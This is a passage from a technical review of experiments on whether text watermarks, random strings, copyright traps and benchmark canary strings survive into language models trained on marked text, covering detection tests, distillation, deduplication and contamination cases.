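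If the model in the unfiltered example above can write only 10,000 different tuples from the marked text, and these make up 1% of its output, it will have used them all after a million scored tokens. There are then about 1,000 more green tokens than expected by chance, which gives a z of 2.3 and a p-value of about 0.01. With more text, the excess stays at 1,000 but the random variation grows, so after four million scored tokens z has fallen to about 1.2 and the p-value has risen to 0.12. The p-value never gets near 0.00001. With a perfect filter, the same 10,000 tuples would give a z of 23.

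Chang and colleagues observed this in practice. The count-based test worked best within about the first half a million tokens from each student, then got worse as they gave it more, up to about ten million. This happened even though they used a filter, which they built from new text by the teacher because a tester would not normally have the student's training data. The filter checked only the window, so a familiar window with an unfamiliar next token would pass. The longer a model writes, the more of these pairs it will produce, because it has already used the likelier continuations.

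Chang and colleagues' own method compares gradients instead of counting tokens. They run the suspect model's answers through a small, fixed model and calculate the gradient, which is the change to the small model's weights that would make those answers more probable. They do the same for answers that the teacher generates with its real key and with each of 999 decoy keys. After removing the directions that unmarked models have in common, they check whether the suspect's gradient is closer to the real key's than to the decoys'. Every position in the text contributes, whether or not its window recurs, and more text only improves the result.

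This doesn't contradict the independence of the green lists, because the student still has to learn the bias from marked text. Also, the teacher and the student answer the same kind of math problem in these tests, so their answers probably share many short sequences. It isn't clear how much of the evidence comes from sequences they don't share. When Chang and colleagues used programming or chat prompts instead, with a three-token window, the method flagged 8% and 4% of the students, respectively, at a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate. The method needs less exact repetition than counting, but it apparently still needs text that resembles the marked text.

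### Text that comes out without having gone in

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can write a long passage word for word even when the passage was not in its training data. These results seem to cast doubt on the claim that a watermark can travel only in repeated n-grams.

They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document, had it always choose the most probable next token, and recorded each case in which it reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 sequences. They deleted every occurrence of the recorded 50-token sequences from the training data, trained new models from scratch, and gave them the same openings.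 The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

In every case they looked up, Liu and colleagues found near-copies that the deletion had missed. One deleted sequence was the famous line from the US Declaration of Independence, but with "(and women)" after "all men". Deleting this version presumably left the usual one in the data.

When Liu and colleagues used a stricter filter, deleting every 50-token stretch that shared a run of just five tokens with any of the recorded sequences, the new models completed only about 1% of those sequences. Most of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that particular list. Liu and colleagues found no cases of what they call creative generalization.

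The strictest filter still allows matching runs of four tokens. With a window of up to three tokens, a scored tuple has at most four tokens, so every scored tuple in a completed sequence could have been in the training data. The experiment shows that a model can produce a long sequence that was absent from its training data, which matters for copyright and privacy, but not that a watermark's bias can appear on short tuples that were absent from that data.

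Liu and colleagues then tried to make models complete a text without giving them its n-grams. They chose recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a New York Times article and a Google blog post about a quantum computing chip. For each text, they made up to 2,000 garbled versions, fine-tuned Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 models on them, and checked whether the models could write the original. They garbled the texts in three main ways:

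- They cut the text into overlapping pieces and surrounded each piece with random tokens. This worked poorly. Most models failed with pieces of 25 tokens, and only some succeeded with pieces of 100.
- They replaced tokens in different positions with random ones. This worked very well. Even a model with half a billion parameters reproduced the text exactly when about half the tokens in each version were random.
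- They switched letters between capitals and lower case at random, so that "Errors are one of" became something like "ErROrS Are OnE of". This also worked in general, and better with larger models.

Random replacement keeps long runs of tokens out of the training data, but not short ones. If each token has a 50% chance of surviving, a given run of three tokens survives in one version out of eight, so it appears about 250 times across 2,000 versions. The model would therefore learn and reproduce a watermark with a two-token window in the usual way.

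Text with random capitals is an exception. A tokenizer splits "ErROrS" into different tokens from "Errors", so the fine-tuning data contains very few of the original tuples. The model can still reconstruct the original wording, though not necessarily its capitalization. If the original was watermarked and the model restores its usual spelling, the green tokens reappear in the output. A model can therefore show the watermark's bias on a tuple it never trained on, provided that it can recover the watermarked text from altered copies.

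This does not help the model with windows outside the marked text, where the green lists remain unrelated to anything it has learned. It also took hundreds of disguised copies of a single short text, made by people who already had the original. Something similar could happen by accident if people copied a popular watermarked answer around the web with small changes, but very few watermarked answers will be that popular.

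## Watermarks carried by word choice: what the experiments found

Most experiments on whether a word-choice watermark carries over follow a design that Sander and colleagues introduced in 2024. One developer owns a chatbot that watermarks its answers. Another fine-tunes a model on data that includes some of those answers, perhaps without knowing it. The first developer then tests that model for traces of the watermark.

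Llama-2-chat-7B, serving as the chatbot, wrote 100,000 pairs of an instruction and an answer with a green-list watermark (a window of two tokens, γ = 0.25 and δ = 3), and another set without one. The researchers mixed the two sets so that 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the pairs were watermarked, and fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on each mixture for three epochs (passes through the data). Testing roughly 100 tokens of the chatbot's own watermarked text gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶. The watermark had little effect on the fine-tuned model's scores on standard benchmarks, so those scores would have given the second developer no reason to suspect it was there.

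### Reading mode: traces in the model's predictions

The most sensitive test in the study is reading mode, which requires open access:

1. The tester feeds the suspect model the opening of a watermarked text, for example "The weather today was cold and".
2. The tester notes which token the model considers most probable next, say "grey", but does not add it to the text.
3. Using the key and the window "cold and", the tester checks whether "grey" is on the green list.
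4. The tester adds the token that really comes next in the text, here "wet", and repeats the process.

The tester scores the model's guess rather than the token in the text, because the text's tokens are mostly green whichever model is being tested. Unless training has biased the model, its guesses should be green at the ordinary rate γ. The tester also skips any window that occurred earlier in the same text, since the model could copy what followed it there.

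The test depends heavily on whether the tester has the texts the model trained on. An owner who has stored every answer given to a suspicious customer may have them. Otherwise, the owner has to use new watermarked text of the same kind.

| Access | Tester has the training texts | Tester has only similar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Open (reading mode) | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% of the data watermarked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5%, below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10% |
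| Closed (generated text) | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% | p below 10⁻⁵ only with about 10% |

Partial knowledge of which texts were in the training data also helps. With open access to the model and 5% of the training data watermarked, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when one in a thousand of the tester's texts had been in the training data, 10⁻¹⁶ when one in twenty had, and below 10⁻³⁰ when one in ten had. Sander and colleagues caution that 5% won't always be enough, because the result depends on the watermark and on how the developer fine-tunes the model.

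They varied the fine-tuning while keeping all of the data watermarked, and scored 10,000 predictions on new texts each time.

| What they varied | Values | log₁₀ p |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (the size of each training step) | 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ | −32.4, −49.6, −58.0 |
| Epochs | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −20.8, −29.2, −33.2, −34.8 |
| Weights trained | all, small add-on only (Q-LoRA) | −32.4, −11.0 |
| Size of the fine-tuned model | 7B, 13B | −32.4, −33.2 |
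| Size of the chatbot | 7B, 13B, 65B | −32.4, −31.1, −31.7 |

The trace is clearer when the model fits the watermarked text more closely, while the sizes of the two models hardly matter. The p-values make the differences look larger than they are. By the formula for z, a log₁₀ p of −32.4 from 10,000 predictions means that about 30% of them were green instead of 25%, and a log₁₀ p of −58.0 means that about 32% were.

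The same applies to further training. Sander and colleagues took a model whose fine-tuning data was 10% watermarked and fine-tuned it again on conversations written by people. In reading mode, log₁₀ p rose from −15 to −8. This made the p-value ten million times larger, but the bias behind it shrank by only about 30%, and the trace was still easy to detect.

Chang and colleagues suggest why the trace survives. They trained two copies of a model on the same teacher's answers, one with a watermark and one without. By comparing how the two sets of weights had changed, they separated the direction of change that comes from learning the task from the direction that only the watermark can explain. They then moved the watermarked copy's weights along each direction and repeated the reading-mode test. A small move along the watermark direction erased the trace, while much larger moves along the task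 direction left it detectable. Ordinary further training mostly moves the weights along the task direction, and a developer without the key would struggle to find the watermark direction.

The evidence of the watermark was also stronger when people, rather than a chatbot, had written the rest of the training data. With 10% of the data watermarked, log₁₀ p was −32 when the other 90% was human text and −15 when it came from the same chatbot without a watermark. Sander and colleagues suspect that the human text shares fewer short sequences with the watermarked text, which would fit the idea that unmarked text dilutes the watermark.

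### A watermarked benchmark in pretraining

Those results all come from fine-tuning. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, studied pretraining instead, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They were concerned about test questions that leak into training data and inflate a model's scores.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reworded the questions of three multiple-choice benchmarks with a green-list watermark (γ = 0.5) and a different key for each benchmark. One science question became "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", in which 73% of the tokens are green. Existing Llama models scored about as well on the reworded science questions as on the originals, although a few questions stopped making sense.

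They then trained billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of web text. During the middle half of training, they replaced 4, 8 or 16 of the 10,000 batches with reworded questions and their answers. These watermarked batches made up 0.04% to 0.16% of the training data, and the model trained on at least 2.5 billion tokens of ordinary web text after the last of them. Each cell in the table gives log₁₀ p, followed by the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

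| Watermarked batches | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | Part of MMLU (325,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 4 | −3.0 / +4.3 | −1.2 / +3.1 | −5.7 / +5.1 |
| 8 | −5.5 / +9.5 | −4.5 / +9.9 | below −12 / +10.2 |
| 16 | below −12 / +18.2 | below −12 / +24.9 | below −12 / +23.5 |

When the leak raised a score by about ten points, the test always detected it with high confidence. Detection was less certain for smaller leaks. With four batches, the model gained three points on ARC-Challenge, the smallest benchmark, but the p-value was about 0.06.

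After the same number of exposures, smaller models had memorized less and showed weaker traces. But models with similar gains in accuracy had similar p-values. A 1-billion-parameter model after four exposures, a 360-million-parameter model after eight and a 135-million-parameter model after sixteen all gained about six points on MMLU, with p-values around 10⁻⁵. The strength of the trace therefore seems to reflect how well a model has memorized the questions.

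The tester had open access to the model and gave it the exact training questions, so the trace was found in the model's predictions, not in text it generated. Sander and colleagues point out that a cheating developer could reword the questions again, or train the model to produce only the answers and not the questions.

The experiment seems to be the closest anyone has come to the situation that the EU's marking rule makes likely, but it still differs from it substantially. In ordinary pretraining, watermarked chatbot text would be scattered through a web crawl. Most of it would appear once or twice instead of in four or more concentrated batches, and it would carry the keys of several companies. No one seems to have published a measurement of whether any one company's watermark is detectable in a model trained on such a crawl, even in reading mode.

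### Students of a watermarked maths teacher

Distillation is a more favourable case for the watermark, because much of the student's data comes from a single teacher. *TextSeal* (May 2026) tested this with reasoning traces, the long working-out that some models write before giving an answer. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, solved 5,000 maths problems under each of three watermarks, all with a window of three tokens: the Gumbel-max rule, TextSeal's two-key version of it, and SynthID-Text.

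Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. Fernandez and colleagues cite its use in Gemini as an example of a text watermark deployed at scale. SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. Suppose there are two rounds and the window is "cold and". The program draws four candidates using the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and gets "grey", "wet", "windy" and "grey". For each round, the key and the window determine whether each token gets a 0 or a 1.

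| Token | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 |
| wet | 1 | 0 |
| windy | 1 | 1 |

In the first round, "wet" beats one "grey" and "windy" beats the other. In the second, "windy" beats "wet", so the program writes "windy". The program settles ties at random. The detector averages the zeros and ones of the tokens in a text. The average is about a half in unmarked text and higher in marked text, because tokens with more ones tend to win. As with the Gumbel-max rule, each token's probability, averaged over all possible keys, equals the model's own. The *TextSeal* experiment used ten rounds.

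The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B for three epochs on only the solutions that finished properly, had the right answer and didn't repeat themselves. They then used reading mode on the same solutions and scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions for each watermark.

| Watermark | Solutions kept | log₁₀ p for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | −24.8 |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | −35.8 |
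| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | −13.5 |

All three watermarks left a clear trace in the student's predictions, even though a scored tuple is four tokens long. The ranking is less informative because TextSeal's figure comes from a test that gives more weight to positions where the model had a real choice, and its student trained on more solutions than the Gumbel-max student did. With equal amounts of data, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace. Gumbel-max had fewer usable solutions because it always picks the same way after the same window, which made the teacher loop. The paper also gives a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal in what looks like the same test, which is hard to reconcile with the figure in the table.

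The signal behind these p-values is very faint. For Gumbel-max, a log₁₀ p of −24.8 corresponds to a z of about 10.4. Unmarked text scores an average of 1 per token, with a standard deviation of 1, so a z of 10.4 over 1.4 to 2.2 million tokens means an average score between 1.007 and 1.009.

Training on the solutions raised the students' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%. The student whose teacher had no watermark did no better than the others.

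A teacher's owner can also design the watermark so that students pick it up more easily. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, start from the green list but do not add the same δ to every green token. They run a second model as a stand-in for the unknown student. If that model gives a token the probability q, and all the green tokens together the probability L, they change the token's logit in proportion to

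q × (1 − L) for a green token, and −q × L for a red one.

In the earlier example, "wet" (30%) and "still" (5%) are green after "cold and", so L is 0.35. The push is 0.195 for "wet", 0.033 for "still", and −0.14 for "grey". It is largest for the green tokens that a student is already likely to write, which it also learns most readily.

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K at strengths that left the teacher equally accurate. The student's p-value was 0.09 with the plain green list and 0.01 with their own method. Neither result is overwhelming, but they calculate p-values from a deliberately cautious bound that understates the evidence. The comparison also shows that a plain watermark, at a strength that keeps the teacher's answers good, may leave too weak a trace to prove that the student was trained on the teacher's output.

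### Traces in answers to chosen prompts

For closed access, Sander and colleagues filtered the suspect model's output with a list of windows from watermarked text. They took the list from the training texts if they had them. Otherwise, they had the chatbot write 100,000 new watermarked pairs and used the windows in those, assuming the same phrases would recur.

One comparison used ordinary prompts without a watermark and analysed 1.5 million generated tokens per run. The average log₁₀ p over ten runs was −4.7 without a filter, −5.2 with a filter built from new text and −5.5 with one built from the training texts. The training-text filter made a bigger difference to the least successful run, where log₁₀ p improved from −1.9 without a filter to −2.4 with the new-text filter and −3.7 with the training-text filter.

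Detection is still much weaker with closed access than with open access. With 10% of the data watermarked and no knowledge of the training texts, 250,000 tokens gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹² with open access, using reading mode, and 10⁻³ with closed access, using generated text. Sander and colleagues also tried a watermark that encodes a short message, which could identify the customer who collected the answers. They recovered more of the message from the suspect model's output when more of the data was watermarked or the message was shorter.

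Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No Trace*, report far stronger results from generated text. Their method, TRACE, is for data set publishers who want to know whether someone has fine-tuned a model on their data. Before publishing, the owner uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reword the data with a SynthID-Text watermark. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it the data set's questions, collects 100,000 tokens of answers and scores the 40,000 tokens where the next word was least certain.

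A separate model measures uncertainty at each position by calculating the entropy, −Σ p ln p. Entropy is 1.39 for the five possible words after "The weather today was cold and", and about 0.06 if "Obama" follows "Barack" with a probability of 99%. The test leaves out predictable tokens like "Obama" because they carry almost no watermark.

| Data set | Llama-3.2 3B | Phi-3 3.8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
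| Medical questions | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷² | 0.05 | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ |
| Dolly (instructions) | 8 × 10⁻³² | 0.03 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| GSM8K (maths) | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 7 × 10⁻³⁶ |

The conditions strongly favoured detection. All of the fine-tuning data was watermarked, the models saw it three times, and the owner asked them the same questions they had trained on. Even so, the results varied enormously, and the same medical data left a very strong trace in Llama but almost none in Phi.

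When the data had no questions to use as prompts, the owner gave the model the beginning of a text and asked it to recall the rest. This gave p-values of about 10⁻⁷ for two sets of multiple-choice questions and 10⁻⁵ for scientific abstracts. Zhang and colleagues also trained the Alpaca model further on 2.94 million unmarked examples. The p-value rose from 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³⁶, so this trace also remained detectable.

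There is reason to doubt the exact p-values, such as 10⁻¹⁷². Zhang and colleagues ran the test on 12 models that had not trained on watermarked data. If the test were well calibrated, about one p-value in fifty would be 0.98 or higher, but six of the 12 were. They also don't mention counting each repeated tuple only once, and p-values can be far too small otherwise. Still, none of the 12 gave a false alarm, and the gap between most of the marked models and the unmarked ones is too wide to dismiss.

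Fernandez and colleagues found that rewording works well on books and encyclopedia articles but poorly on code, where there are few ways to rephrase a line without breaking the program.

### Window size

If a watermark can carry over only through repeated n-grams, it should carry over less well as its window gets longer. Sander and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study. They had Llama-2-7B continue the openings of English Wikipedia articles under watermarks with different window lengths, and fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on the generated text. They then scored 30,000 tokens of the fine-tuned model's own text for each watermark.

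| Window (tokens) | Scored tuple (tokens) | Green list, log₁₀ p | Gumbel-max, log₁₀ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −43.7 | −47.2 |
| 2 | 3 | −10.2 | −18.4 |
| 4 | 5 | −1.4 | −2.8 |

The watermarks were about equally easy to detect in the training texts at every window size, so the difference arose when they carried over to the fine-tuned model. With a window of one token, the trace is unmistakable. With a window of four, the green-list watermark has a p-value of about 0.04, which would not pass a threshold of 0.01, even though every fine-tuning text was watermarked.

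The trace fades over the same range of n-gram lengths in which models stop repeating their training data. In a model's output, few 2-grams are new, a minority of 3-grams are, and most 5-grams are. Those figures come from other models and from whole training corpora, and a fine-tuned model will repeat fewer n-grams from the watermarked texts alone. But the pattern fits the explanation, and it appears with two different watermarks.

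Sander and colleagues also prompted a model trained on watermarked English with the openings of Wikipedia articles. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ when the openings were in English and ranged from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² when they were in four other languages. The model had learned the same bias in every case, but text in other languages shares few token sequences with English, so the bias had few chances to appear.

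Chang and colleagues found the same effect of window size on a much larger scale. They trained 1,200 students of the teacher from the *TextSeal* experiment, using 24 base models, and looked for TextSeal's watermark in the students' answers to new maths problems. At a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, the test that counts favoured tokens detected the watermark in 29% of the students when the window was one token, and in 1.3% when it was three. Their own method, which compares gradients, detected it in 79% and 45%, so it also loses power as the window grows.

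This result differs sharply from the *TextSeal* result, even though the teacher, the watermark, the window of three and the source of the maths problems are the same. Reading the training solutions back to a student gives a p-value of 10⁻³⁶, while counting favoured tokens in what such students write almost never detects the watermark. The students and some of the training details differ, but the kind of test probably explains most of the gap.

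The benchmark study seems to contradict all this, because there longer windows did better. The figures are for ARC-Easy after 16 exposures.

| Window (tokens) | Different tuples scored | Green predictions | log₁₀ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 53% | −6.07 |
| 1 | 28,000 | 53% | −25.89 |
| 2 | 47,000 | 53% | −38.69 |

The bias is about the same in every row, but the number of tuples changes. The test counts each different tuple once, and the reworded benchmark has only 112,000 tokens. With a window of zero, a tuple is a single token, and the model predicted only about 5,000 different tokens in the whole text. With a window of two, a tuple is three tokens, and there were 47,000 different ones.

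A short calculation roughly reproduces the last row. By chance, half of the 47,000 predictions, or 23,500, would be green. The observed 53% is 24,910, which is 1,410 more. The standard deviation is √(47,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 108, so z is 13.0 and log₁₀ p is about −38.3. This differs slightly from −38.69 because 53% is rounded. With only 5,000 predictions, the same 53% would give a z of 4.2 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁵.

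The published p-values correspond to green shares of roughly 53.4%, 53.2% and 53.0% for windows of zero, one and two, so shorter windows may have left a slightly stronger bias here too. If the test with a window of two had scored only 28,000 tuples, log₁₀ p would have been about −23.6, a little weaker than the −25.89 for a window of one. In the 2024 experiment, every window had the same 30,000 tokens, so more tuples could not make up for a weaker bias.

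The effect of window length also depends on the type of test. In the 2024 study, the model wrote its own text, and the longer the window, the less of that text consisted of tuples from the training data. In the benchmark study, the tester read the training questions back to the model, so the model had seen every window many times and a longer window did little harm. A window of two is therefore the better choice for a short text that its owner will later test in reading mode. A window of one works much better for a watermark that has to show up in what another model writes, though it is also easier to crack.

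### Watermarks in ordinary output

The results so far don't show that a reader could detect the watermark in a single text by the fine-tuned model. In the 2024 study's unfiltered test, with 10% of the data watermarked, it took 1.5 million tokens to reach a log₁₀ p of −4.7, which corresponds to a z of about 4.1. Since z grows with the square root of the number of tokens, a single answer of 700 tokens would have an expected z of about 0.1, and random variation from one text to the next is ten times as large.

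The evidence that a model can learn to watermark its ordinary output comes from models trained on little besides watermarked text. In 2023, Gu and colleagues deliberately trained a watermark into a model's weights, because a company that releases the weights can't force users to run a watermarking program.

The experiment in *WoE Wrote It?*, from August 2026, is closer to accidental carry-over because it used a standard fine-tuning recipe that was not adjusted to help the watermark. The teachers were mixture-of-experts models, in which different parts of the network, called experts, handle different tokens. The watermark favours green tokens in contexts that activate certain experts. The teachers continued short openings of web pages, and the student, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was trained on these continuations for three epochs.

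The student has no experts, so it could only have learned to choose green tokens more often in the kinds of context that activate the teacher's experts. These contexts are presumably much broader than an exact run of two or three tokens. If so, the watermark depends less on repeated n-grams, which may be why the detector could flag about four in five of the students' individual texts. The students' perplexity was about 20% higher than their teachers', and their accuracy was 2% to 3% lower.

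## Inserted strings, invented facts and word pairs

A word-choice watermark carries over only if a model reuses short sequences from the marked text. An owner can also mark text with a long string, an invented fact, or certain words repeatedly used together. These signals don't depend on the reuse of short sequences, and each requires the model to retain something different.

| Planted signal | What the model has to retain | Where testers look for it |
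|---|---|---|
| Random string or hidden sentence | The order of dozens of characters or words | The model's predictions |
| Benchmark canary string | The same, well enough to write it out | Answers to prompts that ask for it |
| Invented fact | A link between a name and its attributes | Predictions, and answers to questions |
| Word pairs | A slight tendency to use two words in the same text | Statistics over thousands of generated texts |

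### Random strings

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) proposed a way to mark a collection of documents. The owner draws a string of random characters and adds it to the end of every document before publishing. To test a model, the owner measures its average loss on that string, then on many other strings drawn in the same way but never published. If the model has not seen the documents, the published string should be no easier to predict than the others. The p-value is the share of unpublished strings with a lower loss.

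The unpublished strings show how the suspect model treats random characters in general, so the owner doesn't need a second model for comparison. The test does require open access.

Wei and colleagues trained small models on 100 million tokens of the Pile to see what makes the test more sensitive. Marking more documents lowered the loss on the published string, but marking more than about 200 added little. Longer strings also helped, because the loss is an average over characters and so varies less from one long random string to the next. The same drop in loss then amounts to more standard deviations.

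They also put an 80-character string in 256 documents and increased the rest of the training data to as much as 12 billion tokens. The signal faded in a model with 70 million parameters, but the loss on the string hardly changed in one with 410 million.

Strings like this rarely appear in what a model writes, even when they are easy to detect in its predictions. If each of the 80 characters is one of 100 possibilities, a model that was not trained on the string gives each correct character a probability of about 1%, which is a loss of 4.6. If training raises the probability to 10%, the loss falls to 2.3, and a tester will notice immediately. But the chance that the model writes out the whole string, even after a prompt that leads up to it, is 0.1 to the power of 80. At 90% per character, the chance is about one in 4,600, and at 99% it is 45%. A model must therefore predict each character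 of a long string almost perfectly before the whole string is likely to appear in its output.

To check whether the test works on a large model, Wei and colleagues used hashes that were already on the web. A hash is a fixed-length code that a program computes from a file or other data, and it looks like a random series of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). Many hashes appear in posts on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, trained on these posts, and most of its corpus is public. For each hash, the researchers compared the model's loss on the hash with its loss on random hexadecimal strings of the same length.

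They estimate that detection is reliable for hashes that occur at least 90 times in the corpus. Length also mattered here, as one 128-digit hash that occurred 12 times was ten standard deviations from the average, whereas 32-digit hashes gave strong results only above 100 occurrences. Two of the 128-digit hashes occurred often but gave weak results. Their occurrences were concentrated in a single document, so they appeared in fewer training steps than the count suggests.

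BLOOM's corpus has 341 billion tokens, and current models train on many trillions. More data weakens the signal and a larger model strengthens it, so it isn't clear whether 90 occurrences would still be enough.

The second mark that Wei and colleagues tested, which is invisible to readers, replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Tokenizers treat the lookalikes as different characters, so GPT-2's tokenizer splits a disguised "have" into three or four unusual tokens instead of one. In the stronger version, a random draw decides separately for each word which letters to replace. This version was about as easy to detect as a 20-character random string.

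The lookalikes work less well if many owners use them. Most words have only a few possible lookalike versions, so a model that trains on many marked collections will have seen most of them, and no single owner's choice stands out. Random strings barely interfere with each other because there are so many possible ones.

### Copyright traps

Mapmakers have long added fictitious streets to their maps to recognize copies. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same with books. They used Llama-2-7B to write "trap" passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens and inserted each one up to 1,000 times at random places in a single book. The books then went into the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on three trillion tokens.

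To score a trap, they divided CroissantLLM's loss on it by Llama-2-7B's loss, which adjusts for some passages being easier to predict than others. They report the results as an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen trap from the training data is scored as more likely to have been in that data than a randomly chosen trap they left out. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Trap length | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
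|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long traps repeated many times were detectable. Two existing methods that look for the text of a book without any traps scored 0.513 and 0.524, little better than guessing.

Even with an AUC of 0.748, the test gives only weak evidence about any one book. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the mean score for traps in the training data is less than one standard deviation from the mean for unused traps. Someone with dozens of marked books could combine the results into a much stronger test.

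A thousand copies of a 100-token trap also come to 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the collection. Novelists would not accept that much added text, but a website could hide the traps from its visitors. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a standard crawler collected it.

A hash needed about 90 occurrences in BLOOM, while a trap needed 1,000 in CroissantLLM. BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters and trained on roughly an eighth as much data. Random digits are also harder to predict than sentences, and Meeus and colleagues found that surprising traps work better. For the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to 0.8 for the least. All copies of a trap were also in one book, and the two weak hashes suggest that repetition works poorly when it is concentrated in this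 way.

### What happens when developers remove duplicates

Random strings and traps both rely on repetition, and developers routinely remove repeated text from their training data. The most common filters compare whole documents. A short string hardly makes two different articles more alike, so it usually survives these filters.

Some developers also remove any run of about 50 tokens that occurs more than once. According to *Merlin* (2026), Lee and colleagues showed in 2022 that removing exact repeats cuts verbatim memorization about tenfold. This filter could reduce a thousand copies of a trap to one, and the AUC for a single 100-token trap in CroissantLLM was only 0.55. An 80-character random string is much better evidence than a 10-character one, but it probably exceeds 50 tokens, so the filter could catch it. The 10-character string is too short for the filter to catch but is harder for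 the owner to detect.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, got around the filter by making each copy of a trap slightly different. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on 100 books, each containing ten versions of a 100-token trap: the original and nine copies in which they replaced some tokens with plausible alternatives. The AUC was 0.90 with ten identical copies and 0.59 with a single copy.

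| Tokens replaced | AUC, random positions | Longest shared run | AUC, evenly spread | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 61 tokens | 0.86 | 41 tokens |
| 8 | 0.84 | 42 tokens | 0.83 | 22 tokens |
| 32 | 0.68 | 14 tokens | 0.65 | 6 tokens |

The longest shared run is the longest stretch that any two versions of a trap have in common, averaged over the traps. If the four replacements are evenly spread, this average falls below 50 tokens, so the filter would miss most of these traps. They are still nearly as easy to detect as exact copies. These AUCs are higher than in the earlier study because the model saw the traps during a short fine-tuning run on 8.7 million tokens instead of among three trillion.

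Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a near-copy contributes to memorization compared with an exact copy. In the four models they tested, a near-copy with 10% of its tokens replaced contributed 60% to 65% as much as an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, it contributed 13% to 19% as much.

Paraphrases contributed little, between 0.13 and 0.34, although they kept the meaning. The paraphrases that contributed most also shared the most 4-grams with the original. A near-copy with 15% of its tokens replaced by random ones still contributed 0.43, although the replacements ruin the meaning. The model retained mostly the wording. This fits the experiment described earlier, in which models reconstructed a text from versions with half the tokens randomized.

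Ordinary web text has the same kind of near-copies. In SlimPajama, a public training set whose makers had already removed near-identical documents, Shilov and colleagues looked at 100-token sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each. They estimate that a 50-token filter would still leave an average of 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of each sequence. One source is Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow the same template. Removing exact duplicates therefore weakens a string planted in identical copies much more than one whose owner has varied the copies slightly.

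### Canary strings in benchmarks

The BIG-bench canary string is as long and arbitrary as the strings that Wei and colleagues inserted, yet several models can write it out. Repetition and prompting probably explain the difference. The string was meant to appear in the benchmark's tasks and in discussions of them. Many later benchmarks built their own canary strings around it, and it also appears in blog posts about testing AI. A person who asks for the string by name also gives the model text that often comes just before it.

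If a model reproduces the string, that is close to proof that it trained on a document containing the string. The string has 32 hexadecimal digits, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and no statistical test is needed to rule out a lucky guess. The main alternative explanation is that a chatbot looked the string up on the web, which a tester can prevent by switching off its search tool.

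It does not prove that the model trained on the benchmark's questions, because the document may have been a blog post. There is better evidence for GPT-4. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a test in which the base version of GPT-4 perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 tasks, including one on simple arithmetic. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI for the finding that BIG-bench leaked into GPT-4's training data.

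The case of Gemini 3 Pro is more disputed. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from the string that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The follow-up post, *reasons to care about canary strings*, reports that Google chooses not to filter on canary strings and instead removes benchmark text by other methods, which the post's author considers weaker. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's filter is stronger, because it looks for the questions themselves and catches them whether or not the string is on the page. If so, the string may have come from pages that mention the benchmark but contain none of its questions. The post describes the case of Claude Opus 4.5 as more puzzling, because Anthropic's public statements often strongly imply that it filters on canary strings.

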